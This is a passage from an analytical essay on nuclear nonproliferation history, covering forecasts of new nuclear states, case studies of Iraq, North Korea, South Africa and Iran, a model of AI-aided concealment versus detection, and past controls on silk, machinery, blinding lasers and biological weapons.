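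Warning signs can also mislead. North Korea's order of aluminium tubes with telltale dimensions was a good clue, and samples it later gave the United States had traces of highly enriched uranium. But the aluminium tubes Iraq ordered, which American officials cited as evidence of a centrifuge programme before the 2003 invasion, were for rocket motors.

### Negative feedback in the nonproliferation regime

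The reaction to Khan fits a longer pattern. Setbacks have usually led to new controls in the nonproliferation regime, which consists of the governments, treaties, inspectors and suppliers involved in efforts to limit nuclear weapons.

| Setback | Response |
|---|---|
| India's nuclear test in 1974 | Stricter export controls and the Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| The end of the Soviet Union in 1991 | Joint programmes to secure weapons and nuclear material |
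| The discovery of Iraq's secret programme after the 1991 war | The Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors wider access in countries that accept it |
| The September 2001 attacks and the exposure of Khan | The Proliferation Security Initiative, in which countries cooperate to stop suspicious shipments |

This is the quasi-homeostasis that Jervis described. Homeostasis keeps body temperature nearly constant, for example by making a person who gets too hot sweat, but in politics the correction is only partial. Montgomery expects similar reactions if 3D printing or AI makes weapons much easier to build.

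This pattern counts against the assumption that each new route to the bomb adds to the ones before it. But the reaction occurs only if somebody notices the problem and is willing to act. Unlike sweating, which is automatic, the Additional Protocol took years to negotiate and applies only to states that consent. A reaction can also come too late if the technology spreads quickly or a single new holder could do enormous damage.

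### Warnings of an overloaded regime

Pregenzer (2011), a scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, saw danger in the same accumulation of controls. In *Systems Resilience*, she distinguishes stability, the ability to resist change, from resilience, the ability to keep working despite change. She thinks the regime's vital function is to maintain an international norm against the spread and use of nuclear weapons. If one or two more states got the bomb but the norm survived, she would call that a "point failure" rather than a failure of the system.

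Her main example of the difference comes from forests in eastern Canada. Every so often, an insect called the budworm multiplies and kills large numbers of fir trees. These outbreaks keep fir from crowding out spruce and birch. Eliminating the budworm would make the forest look more stable but put its long-term survival at risk.

Ecologists also describe a four-phase cycle in which a system grows, becomes rigid and tightly connected, collapses after a shock, and reorganises. Pregenzer suggests that the nonproliferation regime may be late in the rigid phase. Governments keep adding controls and retire none, and most of the controls serve the same purpose, restricting supply. Few address why states want the bomb, or what other countries should do once a state has it.

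Controls can also have unintended effects. Export controls may strike other countries as unfair and make nuclear technology seem more prestigious. Scarcity may increase demand and encourage illegal suppliers. Military attacks on nuclear sites may persuade other governments that they need a bomb for protection. Pregenzer lists these as possibilities and says further work would be needed to find out how likely they are.

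The forest comparison has a weakness here. Preventing small fires makes a large one more likely because dead wood accumulates. Controls on nuclear technology would have a similar effect only if they caused demand for the bomb to build up. That might happen in a few resentful governments, but it cannot happen in the many that never wanted the bomb. A growing number of countries able to enrich uranium is a more plausible equivalent of dead wood, though export controls are meant to keep that number down.

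In *Systems Resilience and Nonproliferation*, Pregenzer also gives the opposite reading, that the regime could be in an early phase of growth. Her evidence is experiments such as the Proliferation Security Initiative, which grew from 11 countries to 84. She thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between. The cycle is not much use for forecasting if the same facts fit both the phase before a collapse and the phase after one. She acknowledges that nobody has yet developed a way to measure the regime's resilience.

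The regime has not collapsed in the fifteen years since, and there are still nine nuclear states. This doesn't refute her warning, which had no date, but it gives no support to the idea that collapse was close.

Her practical advice holds up better than the ecological analogy. She recommends reducing states' motives for wanting the bomb, preparing an international response for when prevention fails, and experimenting with new approaches. But Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, warns in a study that trial and error does not work well on problems like nuclear policy, because every attempt has consequences and fixing those can create new problems.

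### Sudden shifts

In *Complexity Science* (2010), Christopher Ford, a lawyer who later led nonproliferation policy at the US State Department, makes a more general argument about unpredictability. He describes experiments in which the physicist Per Bak and his colleagues dropped grains of sand onto a table. Most grains had little effect, but now and then one set off an avalanche whose timing and size nobody could predict. Ford takes this to mean that societies usually absorb shocks but occasionally change dramatically after a small one. He recommends judging policies partly by how well they would work if their assumptions turned out to be wrong.

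The same system can produce both damped reactions and sudden shifts. Suppose each new nuclear state leads *r* others to follow it on average, with *r* below 1. The average total, including the first state, is then 1/(1 − *r*) new nuclear states.

| Average number that follow each new state (*r*) | Total number of new nuclear states |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |

Raising *r* from 0.2 to 0.3 hardly changes the total, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it. If *r* reaches 1 or more, the chain can continue until no candidates are left. A regime could therefore look steady for decades while *r* slowly rose, and then fail quickly. Alliances, inspections and export controls may keep *r* low, so the possibility of sudden failure can be a reason to maintain them.

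Ford (2021), in *Complexity and Nuclear Risk Reduction*, similarly argues that anyone who takes complexity seriously "must prize nonproliferation very highly", because nuclear risks probably rise with the number of players, and may rise very fast. They could rise this fast because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of states. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, while twenty would form 190. Not all pairs are enemies, but each additional state has to take account of all the others.

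Ford also agrees with Kusnezov and Jones that negotiators may find no lasting equilibrium. He thinks the best position for each party keeps changing, so a treaty that permanently fixes one solution is likely to become outdated. But his remedy is more flexible treaties, which could expire after a set time, let the parties adjust their forces within limits, or allow a larger arsenal if an outside country acquires a specified capability. They could also ban harmful effects instead of listing particular weapons. On this view, unpredictability should affect how governments design limits but is no reason to abandon them.

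### A model of hiding and detection

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, David Allison and Stephen Herzog consider what would happen if tools for hiding a weapons programme improved faster than tools for finding one. They call the first group proliferation-enabling technologies, which include AI, 3D printing and design software. The second group, detection-enhancing technologies, includes satellites, sensors and software that searches trade records. The model has four main parts:

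1. The ability to hide starts at 20 points. It grows along an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then more slowly, towards a ceiling of 120.
2. The ability to detect starts at 50 points. It rises in jumps, by 5 points in year three and 4 points in year seven.
3. The gap between the two, hiding minus detection, determines the chance of detection: 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × gap)).
4. States make 0.05 secret attempts a year between them, or one every twenty years. This assumes ten technically advanced states with a 0.5% chance each.

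The third part depends sharply on whether detection or hiding is ahead. Inspectors discover about 89% of attempts when detection is 5 points ahead, but about 21% when hiding is 5 points ahead. The date at which hiding overtakes detection therefore matters most in the model. After that date, about 90% of attempts stay secret, or 0.045 attempts a year.

The scenarios differ in how fast the ability to hide grows. In "Limited AI", it doubles every 36 months, similar to the recent pace of technologies such as 3D printing. In "Disruptive AI", it doubles every 25 months, close to the traditional rate of progress in computer chips. In "Transformative AI", it doubles every 7 months, a rate the study takes from some measures of AI capability. Each scenario also has a version with a "moonshot", an ambitious programme that improves detection by 32 points in three early jumps and makes it more precise.

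| Scenario | Hiding overtakes detection after about | Chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years | The same chance with the moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 6.3 years | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive AI | 4.4 years | 23% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 1.1 years | 33% | 32% |

In another set of runs, states make up to four times as many attempts once hiding is far ahead of detection. This raises the chance in the Transformative AI scenario to 76%, or 59% with the moonshot. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain moderate progress in AI but not very fast progress. In the fastest scenario, they would rely more on export controls, restrictions on model weights and reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

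The model is meant to structure thinking, not to forecast, and its results depend heavily on the curves chosen. Hiding has a ceiling of 120 points, while detection has a ceiling of 59, or 82 with the moonshot, so hiding eventually overtakes detection in every scenario. With Limited AI and the moonshot, this happens after about 10.3 years, just after the ten-year simulation ends, so the near-zero risk in that scenario is partly a result of when the simulation stops.

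The growth rates are also borrowed from other fields. An AI model that can complete longer tasks is not necessarily better at concealing a uranium plant. Montgomery notes that a building full of 3D-printed centrifuges would give off as much heat as one full of ordinary centrifuges, and such heat probably helped reveal a secret North Korean site. Orders for the special metal powders used in printing could also give a programme away. Allison and Herzog reply that past technologies spread slowly because they required skilled people and institutions, and that AI may supply some of the missing skill. They add that commercial AI is so common that many states already have people who can use it. This is a reasonable objection to relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier, but it does less to explain how a state would hide the heat and the purchases.

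One of the study's claims about detection doesn't match its own formula. In the model, inspectors always have at least a 10% chance of discovering an attempt. According to the study, raising this minimum to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. But in the formula, the risk is proportional to one minus the minimum, so it would fall by only about 6%, the drop from 0.90 to 0.85.

The model also counts an undetected attempt as a success and a detected one as a failure. But a secret programme can fail for all the reasons that Libya's did, and North Korea tested a weapon long after other governments had discovered its programme.

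The model's most important omission may be that detection does not respond to proliferation. The study notes that detection has historically improved in response to crises such as the discovery of Iraq's programme and of Khan's network, but in the simulations it improves in fixed years whatever the proliferators do. Discovering one secret programme does not make the next one easier to find, and governments do not spend more on inspectors as the gap between hiding and detection widens. Including such reactions would probably lower the estimated risk when AI progresses slowly. It would lower the risk much less in the fastest scenario, where hiding overtakes detection in about thirteen months and governments would have little time to react.

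## Nuclear weapons: forecasts and what happened

Experts have predicted a surge of new nuclear states many times since 1945, and most of the dates they gave passed long ago. Nine states have the bomb today, far fewer than most forecasters expected. But the United States kept its monopoly for only four years, and many countries without the bomb could build one.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 Bernard Baruch, representing the United States, presented the United Nations with a plan to put nuclear technology under international control. An international authority would own and control all nuclear materials and activities with a military use. Governments that broke the rules would face automatic penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would dismantle its own bombs, but only after this system was working.

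That order suited the United States much better than the Soviet Union, which would have had to give up its programme while its rival still had the bomb. The Soviet government intended to veto the plan, which never got past the UN commission considering it. According to Asterisk, neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. Andrei Gromyko, who later became Soviet foreign minister, was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and said Stalin knew that Truman would not give up his.

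If Gromyko was right, a better-drafted plan would have failed too, which fits the argument that rivals with no authority above them won't hold back. But governments never put the plan into practice, so its failure doesn't show how well international ownership or inspection would have worked. In the 1960s the same two rivals cooperated on the NPT. By then both had the bomb and shared an interest in keeping it from others.

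### The Soviet bomb

American intelligence analysts expected the US nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a survey of six decades of nuclear forecasts, traces their estimates. In 1946 the analysts thought the Soviet Union could produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated this estimate in a report issued in August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

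Spying explains part of the error. Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet spy at Los Alamos, did not confess until January 1950, so the analysts did not know how much help the Soviet team had. If mid-1953 was a fair estimate of when the team could have built a bomb alone, espionage saved it up to four years. But it may have saved much less, because the analysts could also have underestimated Soviet science and industry.

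In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) argues that the Soviet Union was bad at many things but good at large scientific projects. He quotes the historian David Holloway, who found that Soviet physicists kept their professional autonomy even while working for Stalin's police state.

The Soviet test clearly showed that secrecy could fail to protect a monopoly. But it is a poor guide to how fast other countries would build a bomb, since few of them had comparable scientists, a spy in Los Alamos and such a strong reason to match the United States.

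### Forecasts of ten, twenty or thirty nuclear states

Later forecasters mostly made the opposite mistake. Yusuf finds that an overwhelming majority of classified and academic studies from 1949 to 1964 treated further proliferation as inevitable. In 1960 Denis Healey, a future British defence minister, wrote that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" to build the bomb once it was physically able to.

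| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | Twelve countries could make weapons within five years | Three of the twelve ever did: France, China and, in 1974, India |
| Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense, February 1963 | Eight new nuclear powers within ten years | Two, China and Israel |
| President Kennedy, March 1963 | 15 to 25 by the 1970s | Seven nuclear states in total by the end of 1975 |
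| Leonard Beaton, British analyst, 1966 | Up to 32 by 1995 | Eight with weapons of their own |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), 1975 | Ten more countries had the potential and the incentives | Two of the ten, Pakistan and South Africa |

Some of these forecasts estimated only which countries could build a bomb, so it would be unfair to call the National Planning Association wrong because Belgium and Canada chose not to. But Yusuf observes that the most pessimistic experts seldom distinguished between being able to build a bomb and wanting to.

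McNamara did make that distinction in a memorandum to Kennedy. He rated China's motivation as high, Israel's as moderate to high, West Germany's as moderate, and that of the other countries on his list as low or unclear. By 1973 China and Israel had the bomb and the other six did not. He put Egypt level with Israel, and Egypt never built a bomb, but his ratings were still a much better guide than a list of countries with enough engineers to build one. Kennedy left the ratings out when he gave his famous warning at a press conference a month after the memorandum.

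The forecasters were better at predicting which countries would build nuclear weapons than when they would do so. Four of the eight countries on McNamara's list eventually built them, counting India and South Africa. Yusuf finds that every state that built nuclear weapons had been on at least one list of likely proliferators, though North Korea is on none of the lists in the table.

Forecasts also changed sharply in response to recent events. In 1962 Beaton and a colleague, John Maddox, named Canada, India, Israel and Sweden as countries that could build nuclear weapons but had chosen not to, and they expected this to continue. After China tested a bomb in 1964, Beaton's next forecast was the highest in the table. US intelligence named only India as a likely new nuclear state in 1966, which was about right. After India's test in 1974, the CIA named ten. It thought the most realistic policy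 was to "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts", so even some officials who thought proliferation was inevitable saw a reason to slow it down.

Analysts also exaggerated other threats. In 1957 they predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had four. This suggests that their forecasts of nuclear proliferation were wrong partly because they tended to assume the worst, and not only because they misunderstood how technology spreads.

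### How many tried and how many succeeded

In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) counts 31 countries that have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s. Of these, 17 launched one (16 according to another summary of the paper) and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. South Africa later gave up its weapons, which leaves nine.

Whether the nuclear record supports the claim that most actors who want a technology will get it depends on which countries count as wanting it. The ten countries that succeeded were about a third of the 31 that explored the idea, but a majority of the 17 that launched a programme. The second figure is probably the fairer test of the claim, because a government that only looks into the bomb may not want it very much.

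The success rate has fallen sharply, however. Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, also counts 17 programmes and divides them by when they began:

| Programmes launched | Number | Succeeded | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
| From 1970 onwards | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

He measures the time from the decision to pursue the bomb to the first successful test, or to the first operational weapons if a state never tested. The ten later programmes include Iran's, though its outcome was still uncertain in 2012.

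If the starting date made no difference, the chance that all seven early programmes would succeed by luck is about 0.6%. There are 19,448 ways to pick seven programmes out of 17, and only 120 of them consist entirely of successes.

That makes luck a poor explanation, but the result depends on which programmes are listed. Hymans warns that all such lists are unreliable, because governments hide these programmes and scholars classify them differently. He leaves out Nazi Germany and Sweden, which scholars generally think only explored the idea. If both counted as early failures, the chance of seven or more early successes by luck would rise to about 5%.

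The average of 17 years is also based on only three cases. Pakistan took 18 years and North Korea 29, but South Africa took five, which was faster than the average early programme.

Even so, the trend is the opposite of what many experts expected. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within 10 or 15 years even comparatively non-industrial countries would not find it difficult to make bombs. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, who had worked for the US nuclear programme, wrote in 2009 that a well-industrialised country could build a bomb in under three years.

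Hymans's figures do not refute Reed and Stillman. The later programmes were mostly in developing countries, while Germany and Japan, which would probably be among the fastest, never launched one after 1945. The long average therefore reflects only the countries that tried, and may be a poor guide to how long a rich country would take if it started now.

### Motives and alliances

Most governments that could have built the bomb seem not to have wanted it enough. Hymans thinks this is the main reason there are fewer than ten nuclear states. In 1960, American analysts judged that Italy, Norway, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and Belgium would be able to build a bomb but were not interested, and none of them has built one.

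Lack of motive explains less well why programmes failed after governments had launched them. France built a bomb in less than six years, although several of its prime ministers were lukewarm. Hymans suspects that people often confuse cause and effect, since leaders lose interest when a programme is going badly.

A country's motives for seeking nuclear weapons also depend on what other governments do. The same 1960 estimate predicted that America's European allies would hold back as long as they trusted the American promise to defend them. According to Asterisk, allies received this protection on condition that they went without the bomb. The Soviet Union also suppressed any nuclear ambitions in Eastern Europe.

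South Korea's history supports this explanation. The country launched a weapons programme in 1970, when the United States was planning to withdraw some of its troops, and abandoned it eight years later while still under American protection. But alliances can't explain every case. France decided to build the bomb while it was in NATO, and Sweden decided against it despite belonging to no alliance.

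### Treaties, suppliers and sanctions

Hymans agrees that the NPT has closed off the most straightforward ways to get a bomb. But he thinks the treaty became a formidable obstacle only in the 1990s, when governments enforced export controls more seriously and inspectors began to look for hidden sites. The slowdown in his data had begun at least twenty years earlier. Asterisk likewise compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier".

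This is a good objection to crediting strict inspections for what happened in the 1970s and 1980s, but it is less convincing against the treaty as a whole. A country that sees its neighbours renounce the bomb has less reason to want one, even if inspections are weak. All 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed a treaty that made their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone. But governments that didn't want the bomb had little reason not to sign, so a long list of members does not prove that membership changed anyone's mind.

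Controls on suppliers fit the timing better, since governments drew up the first trigger list in 1974. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) explains proliferation by the interaction of suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", the states that try to block sales. When suppliers compete, a buyer refused by one can go to another. She argues that the United States and the Soviet Union blocked this route to the bomb. If she is right, two governments that are bitter rivals can still restrict a technology, provided they dominate the market and neither wants new competitors.

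Kemp's evidence that many countries could develop centrifuges without foreign help limits how much supplier controls can explain. The controls could still have mattered in the 1970s, when fewer countries could do this, and for countries with badly run programmes.

Civilian nuclear power may also have made proliferation less likely, though many people feared the opposite. Miller (2017) argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that a country with a nuclear energy programme is more likely to be caught if it also works on weapons, and would lose more from sanctions. According to Asterisk, sanctions have a mixed record against governments that have decided to build a bomb, but the threat of them has deterred others.

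Deterrence of this kind is hard to measure. If a government gives up the idea of building the bomb because it expects sanctions, it may never start a programme, so in the data it looks just like a government that never wanted the bomb.

### Iraq

The best evidence for poor management comes from Iraq. In 1981 Israel bombed Osiraq, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. According to Hymans, Saddam Hussein had only vague plans for a bomb until then, and the attack led him to commit to a serious programme. He released his leading nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from house arrest and put him in charge. The attack had stirred the scientists' national pride, and for a few years the project made progress.

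Then Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took control. According to a Carnegie Endowment discussion of Hymans's evidence, Kamel abruptly abandoned electromagnetic enrichment, which separates uranium with magnets, in favour of centrifuges. He set scientists against each other and made them repeat work others had done. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, the head of the centrifuge team, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so and promised it in one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the expensive rotor cracked on its first test run.

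Iraq spent ten years and a billion dollars without producing any weapons-grade uranium. Inspectors who arrived after the 1991 war were shocked to find large, well-equipped secret facilities. Hymans thinks a motivated, professional team could have used them to build a bomb within a couple of years, but Iraq's staff were exhausted, cynical and divided. He therefore rejects the common view in Washington that Iraq had been only months away from a bomb.

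He explains convincingly why Iraq had no bomb by 1991, but it didn't get one later because of the Gulf War and the inspections that followed. A badly run programme can still succeed if nobody stops it, as North Korea's eventually did.

The explanations also overlap, because Kamel bought equipment on the black market so openly that foreign governments noticed. Under looser export rules, the same carelessness might have set Iraq back much less.

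Iraq also shows the risk of relying on inspections or air strikes. It belonged to the NPT but hid most of its programme from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out inspections under the treaty. Israel's attack may have turned a vague ambition into a programme, and American bombing in 1991 mostly missed the nuclear sites.

Poor management may explain other failures too. Inspectors in Libya found much of the equipment the country had bought from Khan still in its packing crates. But Hymans acknowledges that the quality of a state's institutions is hard to measure precisely. Someone who already knows that a programme failed can easily find signs of bad management in it.

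Hymans calls the belief that more nuclear states are inevitable "proliferation determinism", and he blames it for encouraging the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American analysts had wrongly concluded that Saddam had restarted his weapons programmes. Some people who think that dangerous technology always spreads will therefore still try to limit it, even by going to war.

### North Korea and South Africa

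North Korea is the best case for the view that a determined government will eventually get nuclear weapons. It joined the NPT, secretly extracted plutonium and left the treaty in 2003. It built a bomb despite poverty, isolation and sanctions.

North Korea's programme was still very slow. By the 1990s American intelligence agencies thought the country had probably built one or two weapons, because it seemed to have enough plutonium and they assumed the remaining work was easy. But its first test, in 2006, largely failed. Hymans counts the 2009 test as the first success, and even that did not work properly.

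South Africa needed only five years, and Hymans considers its programme the only truly efficient one that began after 1970. NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* reports that the country built six gun-type weapons, which work by firing one piece of uranium into another, and had started on a seventh. A middle-sized, increasingly isolated country could therefore build a small arsenal quickly if it chose a simple design.

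South Africa then gave up its weapons. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (Pabian) recounts that the government began dismantling them in early 1990, joined the NPT in July 1991 and told the public only in March 1993. When the dismantling began, the Cold War was ending and apartheid was close to collapse, so the government had much less use for a bomb and good reasons to repair its foreign relations. Outside governments can't easily create such conditions.

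South Africa also kept relevant skills and equipment, and NTI describes it as a possible exporter of nuclear technology and a target for people seeking nuclear material.

Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up the nuclear weapons that the Soviet Union had left on their territory, in return for economic and security assistance. Russia's later invasion of Ukraine has made similar bargains look much less attractive.

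### Iran and the allies since 2025

In November 2026 nobody outside Iran could say how close it was to a bomb. Inspectors had visited its nuclear facilities almost daily until American and Israeli strikes in June 2025, after which Iran shut them out. The United States and Israel began a war against Iran in late February 2026. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the most intense fighting wound down in April but that negotiations over nuclear limits had never got under way.

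The IAEA cannot verify the location or condition of Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* gives this figure as a June 2025 estimate for uranium enriched to up to 60%. At 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as a rough measure of the amount needed for one bomb, so the stock could supply about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before it stopped cooperating.

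Iran says it has not abandoned its obligations under the NPT, but it refuses to discuss inspections while it faces threats of further attack. Some Iranians want to leave the treaty. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has said leaving would be a sovereign but unwise decision, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*.

Forecasts about Iran have a poor record too. Hymans recalls that, according to most official American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s, Iran would have the bomb by 2000. Officials then moved the date to 2005, then 2010, then 2015. More than a decade after 2015, Iran has still not tested a nuclear weapon.

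Hymans's doubts about the predicted dates have held up better than his explanation. In 2012 he pointed out that Iran had needed 25 years to start accumulating uranium enriched to 20%, and he expected bad management to keep slowing it down. By 2025 Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, so management was no longer much of an obstacle to enrichment. Iran's own choices and outside pressure more likely explain why it still had no bomb.

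He also warned that air strikes tend to unite scientists behind their government. Outsiders can't yet tell whether that has happened in Iran, or how much the attacks set back its nuclear programme. The attacks led Iran to end the inspections that had provided the best information about the programme.

The conditions that kept other countries from wanting the bomb may be weakening. The NPT review conference of May 2026 failed partly because of the dispute over Iran. *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020), from the Washington research institute CNAS, credits treaties, American security commitments and tough penalties with limiting proliferation, but doubts that this success will last. It examines South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey as possible future nuclear states. In January 2023 South Korea's president said his country might build its own weapons if the threat from North Korea grew.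 Gheorghe also thinks the United States may be losing the conditions that allowed it to restrain competition between suppliers.

If American security guarantees explain why rich allies never built nuclear weapons, doubts about those guarantees would increase demand for the weapons in the countries best able to build them. South Korea, for example, has advanced industry and a large nuclear power sector, so the 17-year average for Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea is a poor guide to how long it would take.

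### One history and two readings

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, more than eighty years after the technology was invented. Of the 31 countries that explored acquiring them, 21 never did, and no country has become a nuclear state since North Korea's first test in 2006. Allison and Herzog write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that the nonproliferation regime "has contained the spread" of the bomb.

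The same history can also be read more pessimistically. The American monopoly ended in 1949. The NPT recognised five nuclear powers, but India tested a bomb four years after the treaty came into force, and Pakistan followed. Asterisk reports that about two dozen countries keep some ability to build a bomb as a hedge, so the technology has spread much further than the weapon. Controls on the number of nuclear states also did little to limit how many weapons those states built. The United States and the Soviet Union had 57,000 between them at the end of the Cold War.

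Kennedy's forecast of 25 nuclear-armed countries and Beaton's of 32 were not reliable estimates of what would have happened without controls. Some forecasts counted every country that was able to build a bomb, whether or not it wanted one. Subtracting the actual nine from either number therefore doesn't measure how well controls worked.

A forecast can also fail because people believe it and act to prevent what it predicts. Miller argues that the fear that civilian nuclear power would lead to weapons was partly a "self-defeating prophecy", since it prompted policies that made this less likely. Kennedy's warning may have worked similarly if it made governments more willing to negotiate the NPT. But it would have looked just as wrong by the 1970s if it had been unnecessary, so the forecast's failure does not establish that the warning helped.

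Comparing countries doesn't solve the problem either. Most countries with American protection also belonged to the NPT, depended on foreign nuclear suppliers and were vulnerable to sanctions, so it is hard to separate the effect of protection from the others. Nobody can rerun the years since 1945 without only the treaty, or only the export controls, to see what difference each made.

A simplified table suggests how far the number of nuclear states can settle the argument:

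| | Few governments strongly want the bomb | Many governments strongly want the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| **Controls are effective** | Few nuclear states | Few nuclear states |
| **Controls are useless** | Few nuclear states | Many nuclear states |

That only nine states have nuclear weapons is strong evidence against one of the four combinations, widespread demand with useless controls. It is consistent with the other three, so it is not enough to establish that controls worked. Someone can still believe that controls achieved nothing if they accept that few governments strongly wanted the bomb, but they would then have to explain why so few did without crediting alliances, treaties or the threat of sanctions.

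## Controls on other technologies, from silk to autonomous weapons

The bomb may be an exception, because few other technologies depend on a material as hard to produce as highly enriched uranium. Governments have also tried to control things that are much easier to make, hide or carry across a border, with mixed results.

| Technology | What the controls covered | How long they lasted | How they ended |
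|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese silk | Silkworms and the knowledge of how to raise them | Three to seven centuries of trade with the West | The craft reached the Byzantine Empire |
| Byzantine silk | The same, with production only in imperial factories | Very roughly 350 to 650 years | Other Europeans learned the craft, and crusaders sacked Constantinople in 1204 |
| British machinery | Emigration of skilled workers and export of machines | 1719 to 1824 for workers, about 1750 to 1843 for machines | Parliament repealed the laws |
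| Blinding lasers | Use of lasers designed to blind people permanently | Since 1995 | Still in force |
| Biological weapons | Use, and later production and storage | Since 1925 for use, 1972 for the rest | Still in force, though the Soviet Union broke the ban for about two decades |

### Silk and spinning machines

People in China were raising silkworms by the fourth millennium BCE. Silk brought China great wealth as trade along the Silk Road grew after about 100 BCE, which gave foreigners a strong reason to learn how to make it. Emperors seem to have imposed the death penalty on anyone who revealed the secret or took silkworms abroad. Korea and Japan learned the craft fairly early, but the West took several centuries longer. The Byzantine historian Procopius wrote that monks smuggled silkworm eggs to the emperor Justinian in the sixth century. The Byzantines then guarded the secret just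 as closely.

Silk is a difficult case for the view that controls fail whenever a technology offers a large economic advantage, since it was enormously profitable and had no good substitute. But distance probably explains much of why silk-making took so long to reach Europe. Paper also took about a thousand years to get from China to Europe, and China doesn't seem to have guarded it as closely.

Britain tried something similar with its new industrial technology, with much less success. In 1719 Parliament forbade craftsmen to emigrate to rival countries, and it later outlawed the export of many tools and machines. Restricting workers made sense because few books explained how the machines worked, so the easiest way to steal an invention was to bribe a skilled worker to leave. In the 1830s the mathematician Charles Babbage recalled in *On the Exportation of Machinery* that the government had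 feared foreigners would use British machines to compete with British manufacturers. He objected that the ban sacrificed the interests of the people who made the machines.

Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, studied the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of this effort. He found that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity. After Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824, for example, a mechanic could legally move to France and build a machine that his old employer still couldn't freely export. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's article, adds that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance for their trade.

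The laws did not keep the machines in Britain. They may still have slowed some buyers, since a smuggled and insured machine cost more than one sold openly, but evidence about enforcement can't show how much. The blog post attributes the failure to weak customs and security agencies, and notes that even many foreign firms now carefully obey American export rules because they fear the penalties. Britain's failure is therefore a poor guide to what a modern government can enforce.

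China's government had no modern customs service either, so weak enforcement can't be the whole explanation. Britain was trying to control many kinds of machine and thousands of workers, with eager buyers just across the Channel and manufacturers at home who wanted to sell.

### Blinding lasers and biological weapons

The controls on silk and machinery restricted access. Other controls leave a technology widely available but forbid a particular weapon or use. In the early 1990s, governments worried that armies would soon have lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. In 1995 they banned these weapons in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study of attempts to limit weapons since antiquity, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) report that nobody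 had fielded such a laser, although many militaries could have built one.

Armies give up little by obeying the ban. They may still blind soldiers temporarily with lasers called "dazzlers", or kill them with bullets. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the ban's success partly to its narrow scope. They also suspect that it might not survive a war in which lasers meant for other purposes blinded people by accident, because armies would soon start doing it deliberately. The case is still useful because blinding laser weapons have not spread, even though lasers are now almost everywhere.

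The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also banned developing, producing and storing them, but it set up no inspections. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. While the Soviet Union was joining the convention, it was building a second generation of biological weapons in a huge secret programme that continued into the 1990s.

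Scharre and Lamberth nevertheless count the bans on chemical and biological weapons among the most successful ever. This is reasonable given how many countries did not pursue these weapons, but a single programme of that size could have done enormous harm. The violation also weakens the evidence that other countries complied, because if a superpower could hide such a programme for two decades, a smaller programme could have escaped notice.

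### Which controls lasted

Military advantage seems to matter most. The CNAS report by Scharre and Lamberth compares nuclear with chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, but governments that have them keep them because nothing else is as effective. Chemical weapons are useful but not decisive. In the First World War, armies used gas on a large scale to try to break the stalemate, despite an earlier ban on gas shells. By the Second World War, the major powers had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas each but hardly used it in battle, because they knew it wouldn't decide the war and feared retaliation in kind. Japan did use gas against China, which had none.

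Limits on a valuable weapon can disappear quickly when a threat appears. In 1523 Henry VIII forbade anyone in England who earned less than £100 a year from owning a gun. Twenty years later, at war with France, he let every male aged 16 or over have one.

Restraint is easier when a weapon has a good substitute. Dazzlers replace blinding lasers, and British planners in the Second World War expected explosive bombs to work better than gas against German troops landing on a beach.

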